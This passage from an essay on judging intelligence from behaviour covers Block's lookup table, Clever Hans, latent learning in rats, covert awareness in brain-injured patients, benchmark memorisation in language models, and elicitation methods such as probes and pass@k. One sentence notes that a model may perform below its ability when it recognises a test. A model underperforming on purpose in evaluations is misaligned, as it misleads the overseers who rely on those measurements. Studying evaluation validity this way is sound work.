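This is surprising, because Block stipulated that all the machine's replies would be sensible. One way to defend a view of this kind is to look beyond a single conversation. A table made for one hour contains no replies for the sixty-first minute and no information about anything that happened after the programmers finished. In the version with one reply per remark, two judges who typed the same things would get exactly the same answers, and would discover this if they compared notes. McDermott observes that Block's argument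 needs both a fixed time limit and judges who do not compare notes.

Block answered some of these objections. He argued that ignorance of recent news is no sign of stupidity, and that the programmers could imitate an intelligent castaway who had heard no news for twenty-five years. Humans also have a time limit, because they die, and none could pass a test that lasted five hundred years. An objector might reply that human understanding would carry on indefinitely with unlimited memory and no boredom or death. Block welcomes this reply because it distinguishes a language mechanism from the things that interfere with it, and a behaviourist isn't supposed to appeal to such mechanisms. His answers succeed against the behaviourist definition, but an examiner can still extend the test, change the date or repeat the questions, and any of these might expose a particular table.

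McDermott gives a more radical reply, that the table might be intelligent. He argues that people miss this because they compare a person with the simple program that looks up the replies, when they should consider the whole table. He agrees that a table written by actors who imagined all of Aunt Bertha's conversations would only record the actors' thoughts. If one actor typed the replies during the test, it would obviously be cheating. It would still be cheating if a vast team of actors prepared replies to every possible next remark, whether they stayed one step ahead of the judge or two, and preparing the whole hour in advance is the last stage of the same process. McDermott therefore bars any table made this way from the test.

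McDermott then describes another way to make such a table. Suppose that cognitive scientists write an intelligent program that talks like Aunt Bertha. A compiler, which translates and speeds up other programs, often replaces a loop with a longer list of separate instructions. Because the test lasts only an hour, a compiler could in principle keep doing this until only a gigantic list remained, of the form "if the judge has said this, reply with that". The program would give the same replies at every stage. He sees no stage at which it would stop being intelligent, so the final table may be as intelligent as the program it came from.

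There are two difficulties with this. First, gradual changes can remove a property even if no single step removes it, as when someone takes away a heap of sand one grain at a time. Second, to fill in the table's replies, the compiler must find out what the original program would say to every possible remark, which looks very much like running the program on each of them. If the program really thinks, its thinking happened while the compiler was making the table, and the table is a recording of it. McDermott's rule against recordings of the actors' thoughts would then seem to exclude this table too.

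McDermott's argument makes premise 3 less obvious than it seemed. Almost everyone imagines the machine as a clerk looking up answers in a book, and he is right that such a clerk is a poor model for a whole computer, including its table. But his conclusion is almost reassuring for an observer, because the only way he can find to produce the table without help from thinking people starts from an intelligent program.

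### Levesque's adding room

The same argument is easier to judge with arithmetic, where everyone agrees on the right answers. In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, Levesque (2009) replies to the philosopher John Searle, who in 1980 imagined himself in a room with a rule book for answering messages in Chinese. By following the rules, Searle would reply as well as a native speaker without understanding any Chinese. Levesque replaces Chinese with addition and asks what the book would have to contain.

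A person who cannot add sits in a room and receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. She looks up each answer in Book A, which has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on for twenty levels. She opens the chapter matching the first number on the list, then the section matching the second, and continues until the twentieth number leads her to the sum, which she copies out. She gives correct answers without adding anything. But Book A would need (10¹⁰)²⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ entries, so it cannot exist.

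Book B begins with a ten-by-ten table of the sums of single digits. Following its instructions, she starts with the right-hand column of the list and uses the table repeatedly to combine the twenty digits. She writes down the last digit of the result, carries the rest to the next column and continues to the left. Book B is only the length of a pamphlet, so she could memorise it. Levesque says she would then know how to add, even if nobody had told her the marks were numbers.

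Book B still contains a lookup table, and so does the memory of anyone who has learnt single-digit sums by heart. Levesque also considers an electronic device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers. Its 10²⁰ entries were about the limit of what engineers could build at the time. Someone who used it to work through a list of twenty numbers, carrying as she went, would in his view be adding, though in enormous "digits". If she only had to add two ten-digit numbers, and got each answer from the device in one step, he would say that she was not adding at all. An examiner should therefore ask how much a system has left to do after remembering what it can, not just whether it uses memory.

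Levesque concludes that there is no practical way to fake adding long lists of numbers, and that faking Chinese must be harder still. The first claim is convincing because sums have exact answers and an examiner can choose the numbers at random. A table with 10²⁰ stored answers would cover one list in 10¹⁸⁰, so it would almost never help. But people in conversation ask many of the same things, and a vague reply will often pass, which is how ELIZA did so well with so little. A modest store of answers could therefore go much further in an ordinary chat than in the adding room. Levesque's case is stronger under the conditions he has in mind, where the conversation is long and the questioner is trying to catch the system out.

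### Clever Hans

A performer doesn't need a large memory if someone present supplies the answers. Wilhelm von Osten, a retired schoolteacher, exhibited a horse called Hans in Berlin in the early 1900s. Hans answered questions by tapping his hoof, and seemed able to count, do arithmetic, read and tell the time. In 1904 a commission that included the psychologist Carl Stumpf found no sign of trickery. Hans also answered questions from strangers when von Osten was absent, which made a secret code between the two unlikely.

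Stumpf's student Oskar Pfungst then ran experiments, which he described in a book first published in 1907. He varied whether the questioner knew the answer. In one set of trials, the questioner held up a card with a number on it for Hans to tap. Hans was right 98% of the time when the questioner had seen the number and 8% of the time when the questioner had not. A horse that could read numbers would have done equally well in both conditions.

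Pfungst also varied what Hans could see. With large blinkers on, Hans answered correctly in 89% of the trials in which he could still see the questioner and in 6% of those in which he could not, so he was getting the information by sight. Pfungst watched the questioners closely and noticed that they bent forward a little after asking a question, to look at the hoof, and raised their heads very slightly when the taps reached the right number. Hans started tapping at the first movement and stopped at the second. The questioners, including von Osten, did not know they were making these movements. By making them on purpose, Pfungst could get Hans to tap any number without asking a question.

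Like Jones at the chessboard, Hans passed on answers that came from somebody else. The commission looked for deliberate signals and found none. More trials of the usual kind would not have helped, because Hans would have kept answering correctly. Pfungst made progress by observing behaviour alone, because he found conditions under which a horse that calculated would behave differently from one that watched people.

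Hans also had a real talent for observation. He could detect movements so small that people standing beside him overlooked them. His admirers missed this talent and credited him with arithmetic on the basis of the same performance.

### Remembered answers in language models

A language model taking a published test is in a very different position from the person in the adding room, because the argument from size works only if the examiner can draw on far more questions than anyone could store. A list of repairs for all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified would fit easily into any modern model, and OpenAI's February 2026 audit found that models from three companies had memorized some of the material. Stored answers could therefore plausibly explain a high score on such a test, whereas Block's table could never plausibly explain an hour of open conversation.

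An examiner can also use Pfungst's method here, by changing the question so that a remembered answer no longer fits. One way is to write new questions of the same kind. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues wrote new problems to match GSM8k, a popular set of school word problems that had been public since 2021. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. Models that were more likely to reproduce the old problems word for word tended to have larger drops, as one would expect if memory had raised their scores. The strongest models of the time showed little or no drop.

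Huang, Guo and colleagues made a harsher change in *MATH-Perturb* (2025). They altered 279 difficult competition problems slightly, so that each looked much the same but could no longer be solved by the original method. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 16 percentage points lower on the altered problems than on the originals, and one of Google's models scored about 13 points lower. In some failures, the models applied the familiar method without checking whether it still worked.

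These last failures don't fit well under "memory" or "reasoning". A model that applies a learned method to the wrong problem still has to carry the method out, so it is doing more than recalling an answer. It resembles a pupil who has practised one type of question all term and doesn't notice that the exam questions are different. She has learnt some mathematics, though less than her practice marks suggested. An altered problem can also be harder than the original, in which case even a solver who reasoned through both versions would do worse on it. The examiner needs to measure this difference in difficulty, for instance by giving both versions to people who have seen neither.

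The models in both studies are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The method can still be used, but each set of altered problems goes out of date. Once a set is public, developers may train later models on it, and the examiner has to alter the problems again.

### Problems that nobody has solved

Unsolved problems could offer a way out of this race, since a model cannot have memorised a solution that doesn't exist, but the tester has to know that no solution exists. The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind many hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom runs a website that records which of them are open. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive, Kevin Weil, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten of these unsolved problems. Bloom replied that "open" on his site meant only that he knew of no paper with a solution. GPT-5 had found existing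 papers that he had missed. Finding an obscure result under an unfamiliar description is useful and takes some skill, but it is a different skill from solving an open problem.

AI systems have since solved other Erdős problems for which nobody has found an earlier solution. If a proof is correct and a thorough literature search finds no earlier one, we can rule out the simplest kind of false credit, in which a model repeats a complete answer from its training data. The main idea may still have come from a paper on a neighbouring problem, or from a mathematician who supplied it in the prompt. Human mathematicians also borrow from neighbouring problems in much of their work, so it would be odd to hold this against a model. A hint in the prompt is more serious, because the idea may then belong to the person who wrote it, as the pun belonged to Block's programmer.

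Luck and brute force are harder to exclude, which is why the number of attempts matters. A mindless program that wrote out every possible proof in order of length, and ran each one through an automatic checker, would eventually prove anything that can be proved. Suppose a proof takes fifty steps, with ten possible moves at each step. There are then 10⁵⁰ sequences to try, so a system that succeeds within a million attempts was almost certainly not choosing its moves blindly. If the proof takes only six steps, a million attempts would cover every sequence, so success would not be evidence of intelligence.

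An observer also needs to know how many problems the system tried. Solving three of five problems chosen in advance suggests a fairly general ability. Solving three of a thousand may mean that the system succeeds only on problems that happen to suit it, or that those three were easy and no mathematician had spent much time on them.

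## Intelligence without intelligent behaviour in animals and people

People credited Clever Hans with arithmetic he could not do. Psychologists and neurologists have also found several cases of the opposite error, in which an animal or person failed a test despite having the ability. They usually discovered this by changing the test and then seeing the animal or person succeed.

### What unrewarded rats knew about a maze

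In the 1920s many researchers who studied animal learning believed that a rat learns a maze because the food at the end strengthens the movements that led to it. On this view a rat that never finds food should learn nothing. Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik tested this idea in an experiment they published in 1930. They ran three groups of hungry rats through a maze once a day. One group found food at the end every time, another never did, and the third found it only from the eleventh day on. According to UCF Pressbooks' *Psych in Real Life*, swinging doors and curtains kept the rats from seeing past the next junction, so they could not find the way by looking ahead.

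According to Ormrod (2008), in *Studying Cognitive Phenomena with Behaviorist Techniques*, if rats needed a reward to learn, the rats that never got food should not have improved. The switched group should have started improving only after day 11, and then gradually, as the always-fed rats did in their first few days.

That is not what happened. The average numbers of wrong turns, from a chart that UCF Pressbooks provides for students, were roughly these:

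| | Day 1 | Day 11 | Day 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food every day | 30 | 8 | 5 |
| Food from day 11 | 30 | 16 | 5 |
| No food | 30 | 16 | 16 |

Textbooks redraw this graph on different scales, so the proportions matter more than the counts. The switched rats found the food on day 11 only after finishing the run, so it could not help them that day. By the next day, their errors had fallen by about two thirds. The always-fed rats took six days to improve as much, from 16 wrong turns on day 6 to 5 on day 12. One meal seems far too little to teach a rat the layout of a maze, so the switched rats must have learned most of it earlier, when they had no reason to hurry to the end. Tolman called this latent learning.

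Some of the learning was visible before then. Both unfed groups had cut their errors from 30 to 16, so an observer on day 10 could have seen that the rats knew something about the maze. But she would have greatly underestimated them, judging that they knew about as much as the always-fed rats had on day 6.

A change of reward can also make a capacity look smaller than it did the day before. In an experiment by Elliott that Ormrod describes, one group of rats ran a maze for bran mash, which rats love, and a control group ran it for sunflower seeds. On the tenth day Elliott switched the first group to sunflower seeds. They slowed down and were soon slower than the controls, though they presumably still knew the way. Anyone who timed only the later runs would have ranked the two groups in the wrong order.

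Psychologists still disagree about what the maze experiments show. Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory textbooks and objected that many of them treat the results as proof that learning needs no reward and Tolman's explanation as the only possible one. The first objection is reasonable, because rats may find things other than food rewarding, such as being taken out of the maze when they reach the end. But that dispute is about how the rats learned. The experiments still show missed capacity, because the rats had learned by day 10 and their errors did not show how much.

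Tolman's explanation was that rats form a "cognitive map", a representation of where things are in relation to one another. With Ritchie and Kalish, he tested this in 1946 by training rats on a roundabout route to food, then blocking it and offering 18 other alleys. A rat that had only learned to run down a particular alley should have picked one next to the blocked alley. Few did, and the most popular choice by far was an alley that pointed towards where the food had been. This looks like evidence of a map, but there was a lamp near the food, and critics have suggested that the rats simply ran towards the light. An experiment can therefore show that an animal has a capacity without showing what kind of competence lies behind it.

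Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, disputes the common story that Tolman gave up behaviourism when he wrote about cognitive maps in 1948. Either way, all of Tolman's evidence for these maps came from where his rats ran and how fast.

### Following instructions without moving

Severe brain injury can leave a person awake, with open eyes, but showing no sign of understanding or intention. Doctors call this the vegetative state or, more recently, unresponsive wakefulness syndrome. They have traditionally diagnosed it at the bedside by asking the patient to squeeze a hand or look at an object. *Can she hear me?*, a paper on the experiences of such patients, points out that physical movement was long the only reliable proxy for these mental functions. A patient who understood every word but could not move would have failed the examination, like Block's thinker paralysed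 by curare.

In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues found what seemed to be a real case in a 23-year-old woman who had been in a vegetative state for five months after a traumatic brain injury. They put her in a functional MRI scanner, which tracks changes in blood flow in the brain, and asked her to imagine playing tennis and then to imagine walking through the rooms of her home. Each request produced its own pattern of brain activity. The review *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* reports that both patterns were similar to those of healthy volunteers.

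Critics objected that the response might have been automatic. The brain reacts to familiar words even when a person does nothing with them, so hearing "tennis" might activate areas that control movement without any decision to imagine a game. The objection has some basis, because some unresponsive patients process speech without giving any evidence that they are conscious of it. *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients* treats them as a separate group for this reason.

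Owen and colleagues replied that the woman's activity lasted for the full thirty seconds of each task, until they told her to rest, whereas an automatic reaction to a word should fade within a few seconds. They also noted that a healthy volunteer did not show the same activity after hearing a sentence that mentioned tennis but gave no instruction to imagine anything. I find the duration persuasive but not conclusive, because nobody knows exactly how long an automatic reaction might last in a damaged brain.

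A later experiment answered the objection better. In 2010 Martin Monti, Owen and others reported on 54 patients with severe disorders of consciousness, five of whom could change their brain activity on request. They asked one of these five patients simple questions about his family, and told him to imagine tennis for one answer and his home for the other. His brain activity matched the correct answer for five of the six questions and showed no clear pattern for the sixth. Automatic reactions to words cannot easily explain this, because the cue to begin was the same word whichever answer was right, and he had to know the answer to choose what to imagine. Someone producing one of the two patterns at random would have a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right, so luck is unlikely but possible.

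In *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024) looked for the same ability in a much larger group, using pooled data on 353 adults from six centres in several countries. Each patient had a standard bedside examination and, within a week of it, a test with functional MRI, EEG (electrodes on the scalp that record electrical activity) or both. The instructions in the brain tests included "imagine playing tennis" and "imagine opening and closing your hand". Of the 241 patients who did not visibly follow commands at the bedside, 60 (25%) followed them in at least one brain test.

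The examiners had diagnosed 140 of those 241 patients as in a coma or a vegetative state, and 28 of these (20%) followed instructions in a brain test. The other 101 already showed some signs of awareness, such as following a moving object with their eyes, and 32 of them (32%) followed the instructions. *Can she hear me?* puts the figure for vegetative patients at up to one in four, a little higher than this study found.

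Bodien and colleagues also tested 112 patients who *could* visibly follow commands or speak intelligibly. The brain tests detected a response in 43 of them and missed the other 69 (62%). Among healthy volunteers, the centres' methods had detected a response in 70% to 100%, depending on the study.

One likely reason is that the brain tests are harder. A patient can pass a bedside test by responding once to a single command, but in the scanner she has to remember an instruction and imagine the same thing on and off for several minutes. Patients' alertness also varies from hour to hour. Finally, the researchers set strict statistical thresholds so that random fluctuations would rarely count as responses, but these thresholds often exclude weak, real responses too.

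So a negative scan is fairly weak evidence that a patient cannot follow instructions. Suppose a doctor thinks, before the scan, that there is a 40% chance that the patient can. If the test misses 62% of patients who can follow instructions and never gives a false positive, a negative result should lower her estimate only to about 29%. A positive result should raise it to about 84%, even if 5% of patients who cannot follow instructions pass by accident.

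The two kinds of brain test hardly agreed with each other, which raises the question of how often such accidents happen. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, functional MRI and EEG scored between 0.02 and 0.04. Bodien and colleagues suggest that patients' awareness fluctuated between tests, or that the two techniques measure somewhat different things. Counting each kind of test once per patient, the 241 unresponsive patients had about 320 tests, so an accident rate of 5% would produce about 16 positive results. Noise could account for the 60 positive patients only if the rate were much higher. That is possible for some methods. In 2013 Goldfine and colleagues reanalysed an earlier EEG study of vegetative patients and argued that its positive results depended on faulty statistical assumptions.

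The 25% figure is also not an estimate for all such patients, because the rate at individual centres ranged from 2% to 45%, and the patients tested long after their injuries were those who had survived and reached a specialised hospital. The study does provide fairly good evidence that a bedside examination can miss an ability that a brain test detects, and that the reverse happens even more often.

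### Infants who search in the wrong place

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget described a mistake that babies make between about 8 and 12 months of age. An adult hides a toy under a cloth at place A, and the baby finds it. After they repeat this a few times, the adult hides the toy under a second cloth, at place B, while the baby watches, and the baby reaches for A again. Piaget thought that babies of this age do not yet understand that an object exists independently of what they do with it, so they treat lifting the cloth at A as the way to get the toy.

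But the mistake depends on how long the baby has to wait. Adele Diamond (1985) tested babies repeatedly over several months and found that they made the mistake after a delay of less than two seconds at seven and a half months, but could usually manage about ten seconds at twelve months. This looks more like poor memory, or difficulty holding back a movement that has just worked, than a wrong idea about objects.

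To find out what babies know without asking them to reach, psychologists measure how long they look. Babies tend to look longer at things that surprise them. Renée Baillargeon and colleagues (1989) showed 8-month-olds an object in one of two places and then hid both places behind screens. After 70 seconds, a hand brought the object out from behind one of the screens. The babies looked longer when it came from behind the wrong screen, which suggests that they remembered where it was for over a minute. Ahmed and Ruffman (1998) tested both searching and looking, and found that babies who searched in the wrong place still looked longer when somebody else took the toy out of that place.

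If longer looking means surprise, these babies knew where the toy was and the search test failed to detect that knowledge. Several psychologists doubt that longer looking does mean surprise. Much of the dispute concerns another of Baillargeon's experiments, in which a screen swings up and over like a drawbridge. With a box in its path, babies of four and a half months looked longer when the screen seemed to pass through the box than when it stopped against it. Baillargeon took this to show that they knew the hidden box was still there. But a screen that swings all the way over also moves more than one that stops, and Rivera, Wakeley and Langer (1999) argued that babies just like to watch movement. Baillargeon's best answer was her control condition, in which there was no box in the way and babies showed no such preference for the full swing. Others then found that the result could depend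 on how familiar the babies already were with the moving screen, so the control does not settle the matter.

A more interesting doubt is that babies may remember a hidden toy only faintly, well enough to notice when it turns up in the wrong place but not well enough to guide a hand to the right one. Munakata and colleagues (1997) tested the rival explanation, that babies know where a toy is but cannot organise the movements to get it. They taught 7-month-olds to fetch a toy by pulling a towel or pressing a button. The babies did this more often when they could see the toy through a transparent screen than when an opaque screen hid it, though the movements were the same. So difficulty with the movements cannot be the whole reason babies fail to retrieve hidden things. On the faint-memory account, the looking test and the search test draw on the same memory but require different strengths of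 it, so there may be no simple answer to whether the baby "really" knows where the toy is.

Older children have a similar gap. Babies only a few months old look longer when a ball seems to have rolled through a solid wall. Yet when Berthier and colleagues (2000) rolled a ball behind a screen with four doors and let children see the top of the wall that would stop it, most two-year-olds opened the wrong door. Three-year-olds did much better. The two-year-olds could move well enough to open any of the doors. They may have been able to recognise an impossible result once they saw it, but not to work out beforehand where the ball had to be. These are different abilities, and it would be a mistake to infer the second from the first.

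Linda Smith, Esther Thelen and colleagues (1999) went further and questioned whether the baby's mistake has much to do with hidden objects. They produced it without hiding anything, by drawing the baby's attention to one lid and then to another. They also reduced it by having the baby sit while reaching to A and stand while reaching to B, a change of posture that seemed to break the habit. In their view, the baby's memory, attention and recent movements together produce the reach, and there is no stored knowledge of the toy's location that the reach fails to express. Ryle would have liked this view. But someone who accepts it still has to say what the baby could do under which conditions, and the looking experiments help to answer that.

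### Changing the incentive, the demands or the channel

Each of these demonstrations used a different change. Tolman and Honzik gave the rats an incentive. Owen's group gave their patient another channel through which to respond, from muscles to blood flow in the brain. The infant researchers reduced the demands of the task, since a baby who only has to look does not have to plan a reach or resist repeating one. (Looking is also a different channel, and one change often brings another with it. The scanner removed the need to move, but it added several minutes of concentration, which probably explains many of the patients it missed.)

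Such a change uncovers a capacity only if it removes an obstacle without supplying the capacity itself. The food meets this condition, because a rat could not have learned the whole maze from one meal. The instruction to imagine tennis also meets it, because it told the woman what to do but could not have taught her to understand English. The infant experiments are the weakest of the three examples, because the easier test may have measured a smaller capacity instead of revealing the one the search test was meant to measure.

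These cases are bad evidence for the strong conclusion that an observer can record only appearances. We know that the rats had learned the maze because Tolman and Honzik observed them, and we know about the woman because Owen and colleagues observed her. Their capacities were hidden only from a particular test. These are the cases somebody happened to find, though, and there may be others that no test will ever uncover. A patient whose injury prevents both movement and any recognisable pattern of brain activity could understand everything and remain undiscovered for life. That possibility is a reason to doubt some negative results, but not the positive ones. Whether such a patient can be discovered also depends on the tests available at the time. A neurologist in 1990 might have put Owen's patient among the cases that nobody could ever check.

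The weak conclusion still holds, and the cases make it more specific. Failing a test is evidence against a capacity only to the extent that someone with the capacity would have passed. Patients in the scanner who had the capacity would have passed less than half the time. An observer also shouldn't keep testing until one result is positive and then ignore the rest. If each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, someone without the capacity has a 64% chance of passing at least one of twenty independent tests.

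Failing several tests can be good evidence that someone lacks an ability, provided that the tests would miss it for different reasons. If three tests each miss 62% of the people who have an ability, and their misses are independent, all three will miss only about 24% of those people. If the misses have a common cause, the second and third tests add almost no evidence. For example, a patient who has lost her hearing will not respond to a spoken request to squeeze a hand, imagine playing tennis or imagine walking through her home.

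## Unshown abilities in language models

Unlike Pfungst and Owen, someone who examines a language model can put the same question to the same subject a thousand times, and unless she lets it keep a record, it will not get tired or learn from the test. Examiners can still miss abilities, but this is now easier to detect, because a model's score can change by tens of percentage points when the examiner changes only the way she asks. Engineers call the effort to bring out a model's abilities *elicitation*. It includes better prompts, tools, repeated attempts and further training.

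### How the asking changes the score

Language models sometimes fail a test only because their answers are in the wrong format. Many maths tests use a program that checks for the final answer in a particular place and marks a correct answer wrong if it appears elsewhere. This most affects base models, which have learnt to continue text but have not been trained to answer questions. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, noticed that base models often gave badly formatted or nonsensical replies when the prompt contained no worked examples. The same models solved hard problems when given enough attempts.

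Other failures occur because a question requires something besides the ability the examiner wants to test. Language models were notorious for miscounting the r's in "strawberry". *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) explains that a model receives the word as a few tokens, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", not as ten letters, and compares the failure to a problem of perception rather than of thinking. An examiner can check this by putting spaces between the letters. If the model then gets the number right, it could count all along, although it may still be bad at spelling.

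People make mistakes like this too. Many say "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though they know the ark was Noah's. Early and smaller language models often gave the same answer. Saying "two" doesn't show that a person has never heard of Noah, and a direct question would settle it. Grzankowski and colleagues argue that a failure is good evidence that a capacity is missing only if nothing else explains the failure equally well.

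Whether a model shows an ability also depends on its memory, its tools and the room it has to write out its working, as with the model that could multiply only when it wrote out the steps. A model may also perform below its ability when it identifies the situation as a test.

### Reading probabilities instead of answers

An examiner who can see the probabilities a model gives to possible next tokens can compare the probabilities of two possible answers without waiting for the model to produce one. The infant researchers did much the same when they compared how long babies looked at two events.

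Psychologists use false-belief tests to find out whether children understand that other people can be wrong. To test a language model, an examiner can give it a story in which Anna puts her keys in a drawer and leaves, and Ben moves them to a cupboard while she is away. The story ends with "Anna looks for her keys in the", and the examiner checks whether the model gives "drawer" a higher probability than "cupboard". In a second version Anna watches Ben move the keys, so "cupboard" should be more probable. Trott, Jones and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Do Large Language Models Know What Humans Know?* and found that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, did clearly better than chance but worse than people.

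This way of testing demands very little of the model, which has no instructions to interpret and nothing to explain. Hu and Frank (2024) compared more and less demanding tests of the same abilities, including analogies and judgements of grammar, in *Auxiliary Task Demands Mask the Capabilities of Smaller Language Models*. Models did better on the less demanding tests, and the difference was largest for small models. A demanding test can therefore exaggerate how much more a large model knows than a small one.

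But a model can give the right word a higher probability than the wrong one without being able to answer the question. If "drawer" has a probability of 3% and "cupboard" 2%, the model passes the comparison but would still usually write something else. The higher probability might also come from a simple pattern in stories, where characters tend to go back to where they left things, which is why the second version of the story is important.

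### Facts that a model does not state

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked whether models hold more facts than they state. To answer this they needed a definition of knowing a fact, and they chose a comparative one. Take a question, its correct answers (there may be several wordings) and some plausible wrong ones. Then choose a method that uses information from the model to give each answer a score. The degree of knowledge is

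K = (pairs in which the correct answer outscores the wrong one) / (all pairs of a correct and a wrong answer).

K is 1 when every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one. Answers can be scored by an external method, which uses only the probabilities of the model's outputs, or an internal method, which can also use the numbers inside the model as it processes the question and a proposed answer. If an internal method gives a clearly higher average K than any external method, the model has what Gekhman and colleagues call hidden knowledge.

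The researchers tested three fairly small models, from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, on roughly 1,700 questions about people's spouses, the makers of products, musicians' record labels and the writers of books. Each model produced 1,000 answers to each question, and another language model marked them. If the true answer was not among them, the researchers added it. For the internal method they used a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on other questions to tell from the model's internal state whether an answer was correct.

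The probe gave a higher K than the best external method for every model and every type of question. On average, its K was 40% higher, which would turn a K of 0.5 into 0.7. The difference was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76%, "Volvo" about 1% and "Volvo Buses" almost nothing. Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. Gemma's probabilities ranked the correct answer higher in only three, so K was 0.375. The probe ranked it higher in all eight, but its highest score, for "Volvo Buses", was only 0.465 on a scale where 1 means certainly correct. So "perfect" knowledge in this sense means that the correct answers score higher than the wrong ones, not that anything in the model marks them as true.

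For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2% under stricter conditions, which also required that the model had never given the correct answer in other words. Some of these cases may be luck, since with ten wrong candidates, a random ranking would put the correct answer first one time in eleven. But luck cannot explain why the probe did better in all twelve combinations of model and question type.

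People can similarly recognise a name they could not recall. It matters which capacity the examiner is asking about. Gemma cannot reliably name the maker of the bus, but a trained classifier can read a signal inside it that separates the right name from the wrong ones, though the model itself may never use that signal.

An observer could detect some of this knowledge without looking inside the models. Gekhman and colleagues also showed each model a proposed answer, asked whether it was correct and measured the probability the model gave to "True". For every model and type of question, this probability ranked the answers better than the model's probability of producing them. So it is sometimes better to test a model by asking it another question than by measuring how likely it is to produce an answer.

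### Many attempts at one problem

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p each time it tries, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, a single attempt will almost certainly fail. But the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. To score a whole test, researchers average the chance of at least one success over all the problems.

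If a model succeeds once in fifty attempts, whether it can do the task depends partly on who picks out the success. When a program can check each attempt, such as a software fix or a formal proof, the user can run the model a hundred times and keep whatever passes. Without such a check, she can't tell the two or so good answers from the rest. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, a correct answer appeared among the 1,000 attempts for 44% of the questions. Pass@k would count all of these as successes, because the examiner uses an answer key to find the correct attempt. Choosing the answer that the probe ranked highest gave a correct one for only 24% of the questions, not much more than the 21% the models got with a single ordinary answer.

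Pass@k also rewards guessing, and more so as k grows. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition often used to test AI models, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A blind guesser has a 1 in 1,000 chance on each attempt, which gives a pass@256 of about 23%, and with 5,000 attempts would solve about 99% of the problems. Yue and colleagues point out that even picking tokens at random would produce a correct solution, given an astronomical number of attempts. Any chance of success above zero pushes pass@k towards 100% as k grows, so a high score is evidence of ability only if k is small enough that a guesser would nearly always fail.

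Checking a model's reasoning as well as its final answers allows a somewhat larger k, the number of attempts per problem. Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning by hand for the hardest school maths problems their base model had solved, those it got right in fewer than 5% of attempts. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one correct answer came with sound reasoning.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

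In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the kinds of attempt that succeeded more likely. Much of the progress in models that reason at length before answering came from this method. Yue and colleagues used pass@k to test whether this training gives models new abilities or makes them more reliable at what they could already do.

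They compared base models with versions trained in this way, on problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. For programming and visual reasoning, the starting models had already had some training in following instructions. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the success rate of single attempts from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts.

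A test with two problems shows how this can happen. Suppose the base model solves the first in 10% of attempts and the second in 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. With one attempt at each problem, the average score rises from 6% to 45%. With a hundred attempts, it falls from about 93% to 50% because the trained model can no longer solve the second problem. If training had instead reduced the second rate to 0.1%, a hundred attempts would probably still miss the ability, but ten thousand would almost certainly reveal it.

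Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning was already present in their base models. Part of their evidence is that a base model gave high probabilities to solutions written by its trained version, as expected if it could have written them itself. But they checked this on only two problems, using sixteen of the trained model's solutions to each, so this evidence is much weaker than the pass@k results. They also found that distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, raised the weaker model's success rate at every number of attempts, and concluded that distillation can add new ways of reasoning.

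Critics have questioned how Yue and colleagues counted successes and how long the models had been trained. Wen and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct, and found that reinforcement learning then helped even when models had many attempts at each problem. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, trained a model for much longer and reported that it found strategies the base model did not find even when sampled many times.

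Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, explain how greater reliability at each step of a problem could produce a new ability. If a problem takes five steps and a model gets each step right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem about 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). If training raises the success rate for each step to 70%, the model solves the problem 17% of the time. They tested this with unfamiliar algebraic puzzles, such as combining the settings of an imaginary cipher machine, by training models only on single operations and then giving them chains of two to five. Of the tasks that a base model had failed in all of 128 attempts, 22.6% became solvable in at least one attempt in eight, and the average success rate on these newly solvable tasks was about 60%.

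Wang and colleagues call this a new capability because they hold that a model lacks a capability if it fails "despite exhaustive sampling". But 128 attempts are not exhaustive. A model that succeeds 0.24% of the time has a 73% chance of failing 128 times in a row, and a 91% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. Much of the dispute seems to be about how many attempts to allow, since the same improvement could count as a new ability to someone who stops at 128 and as better reliability to someone who continues to 1,000.

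There is also a real limit on what a model can learn from its own attempts. A common training algorithm gives each attempt a reward r of 1 or 0 and compares it with the others in its group:

advantage = (r − group average) / (spread of the group's rewards + a tiny constant).

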